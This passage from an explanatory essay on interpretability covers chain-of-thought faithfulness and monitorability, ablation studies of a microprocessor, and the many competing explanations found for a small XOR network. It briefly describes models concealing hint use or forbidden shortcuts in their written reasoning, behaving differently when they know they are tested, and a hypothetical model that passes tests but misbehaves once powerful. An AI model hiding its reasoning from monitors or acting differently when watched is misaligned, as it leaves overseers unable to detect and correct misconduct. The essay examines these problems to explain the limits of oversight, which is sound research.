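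A self-report is best treated as a hypothesis about the mechanism, possibly a good one. It gains some support if it correctly predicts new errors or the results of interventions, but very little from sounding sensible or matching the answer. The same is true of the rules that models stated for ConceptARC puzzles.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This can be better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the model reads its own text as it continues and can use it to store intermediate results. A model that can't multiply two long numbers in one step may manage it by writing down the partial products, and the text is then part of how it computes the answer.

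We can test whether a model uses the reasoning it writes by changing the text. If we change a partial product from 340 to 350 and the final answer rises by 10, the model was using that number. If the answer stays the same, the model either corrected the mistake or got its answer some other way. Schoen and colleagues changed how models behaved by altering what the models wrote about being tested.

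A model's written reasoning may affect its answer and still leave out something important. For example, the model could copy an answer from a hint and write a sound argument for it without mentioning the hint. Developers who read a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour therefore need to know how often the reasoning would reveal it, a property they call monitorability.

AI models' written reasoning, called their "chain of thought", may be getting harder to monitor. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI also reported that Astra "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI researchers had helped write a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but fragile. The company still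 said it would deploy Astra with additional monitoring of this kind.

A drop in monitorability mostly affects what we can infer from reasoning that shows no sign of misconduct. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model used a forbidden shortcut, and that it never mentions a shortcut it did not use. If it mentions 80% of the shortcuts it does use, seeing no mention lowers the probability to about 17%. If it mentions only 30% of them, the probability falls only to about 41%. In both cases a mention shows that the model used the shortcut, but we would see fewer mentions in the second.

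### Lessons from a microprocessor

Full access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic computer chip. Engineers already know how such chips work at every level, so the researchers could check whether the methods gave the right answers.

In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors in a simulated chip one at a time and checked whether it could still start three video games. Without certain transistors, the chip could not start one particular game but could still start the others. Transistors do simple, general jobs, such as helping to add numbers, and one game may need a job that the others do not. But a neuroscientist who saw this pattern in a brain might conclude that the parts involved specialised in one task. Jonas and Kording concluded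 that the methods revealed real structure in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

It would be the same mistake to conclude from the rat experiment that the hippocampus stores a map. Packard and McGaugh asked a narrower question, whether rats that had switched to turning still remembered the place, and each possible answer predicted a different result. Disabling parts is most useful when we already have competing hypotheses about what should happen. Without them, we may learn only which parts matter.

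### Thousands of explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards for explaining a network pick out a single explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, on a task called XOR. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to do this, including:

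- check that at least one input is 1, and that they are not both 1
- check whether only the left input is 1, check whether only the right one is, and output 1 if either check succeeds

The team first looked for parts of the network that could do the whole task alone, and found 85. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each part as simple logical steps. An average of 535.8 interpretations fitted each part, for a total of 45,543.

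They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and using swaps like the one in the three-number example to look for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network so that every swap gave the predicted result, including matches for both algorithms. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another.

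As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

Some of this may be due to the task, since XOR has only four possible pairs of inputs and so gives an explanation few chances to fail. When the researchers trained a network on several such tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. LLMs learn far more than four. But the researchers also found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would, which seems fair.

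The standard for the 85 parts was also rather weak. A part that can do the task alone is not necessarily the part the full network relies on. By day 16, the rats had two memories that could each lead them from the usual start to the food, but only one was controlling their choice. We could test the parts more strictly by removing each one from the full network and seeing what changes. This would not rule out the 159 matches, because they had already passed tests in the full network.

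Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation. Some of the explanations might each be partly right, since a network can do the same job in several ways at once. For example, Zhong and colleagues found networks running several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

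### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is that an explanation only has to be useful. If it lets us predict and control the network, we may not need to know whether another explanation would have worked too. Physicists, for example, accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

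Critics warned that interventions that swap a model's activations can switch on normally dormant pathways, and so give a false picture of how the model works. Researchers defending one such method replied similarly that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model, which was what they wanted from it.

This is a good reply if we know what we want to predict. All 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network predict the same answers, so someone who only needs the answers can use any of them. But some of them make different predictions about what would happen if we damaged a particular neuron or trained the network further. Someone who plans to do either needs to rule out the interpretations that would give the wrong prediction, but may not need to narrow them down to one.

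The reply is weaker when people want to use an explanation far outside the conditions in which they tested it. Anthropic hopes that understanding models' mechanisms will help people check whether models are aligned with human values. Suppose two explanations fit everything a model does in tests, but under one of them it would behave badly once it had real power. The test results can't show which explanation is right. Researchers would need an intervention for which the two explanations predict different results, such as changing whatever internal variable represents that the model is in a test.

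### Using each to check the other

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a case where internal evidence supports predictions about new behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B, an LLM from Meta, reportedly uses one mechanism to add ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. If so, we can expect it to handle combinations that nobody has tested. A high test score alone would not justify that expectation. The paper adds that the prediction holds only if the model keeps using this mechanism and the mechanism keeps controlling the answer.

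Behavioural tests can check that condition. We could ask the model the same sum in many forms, such as what month comes five months after October. If it failed only on questions about months, we could look inside again to see whether the addition mechanism had been inactive, or whether it had produced the right number and the model had then turned that number into the wrong month. These two faults would look the same in behavioural tests but need different repairs.

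Packard and McGaugh also needed both kinds of evidence. If they had silenced a brain region on day 16 but started the rats from the south as usual, the rats would probably have found the food, whether by habit or by remembering the place. If they had started the rats from the north without silencing anything, the rats would have made the old turn, and the researchers might have concluded that the rats had forgotten where the food was.
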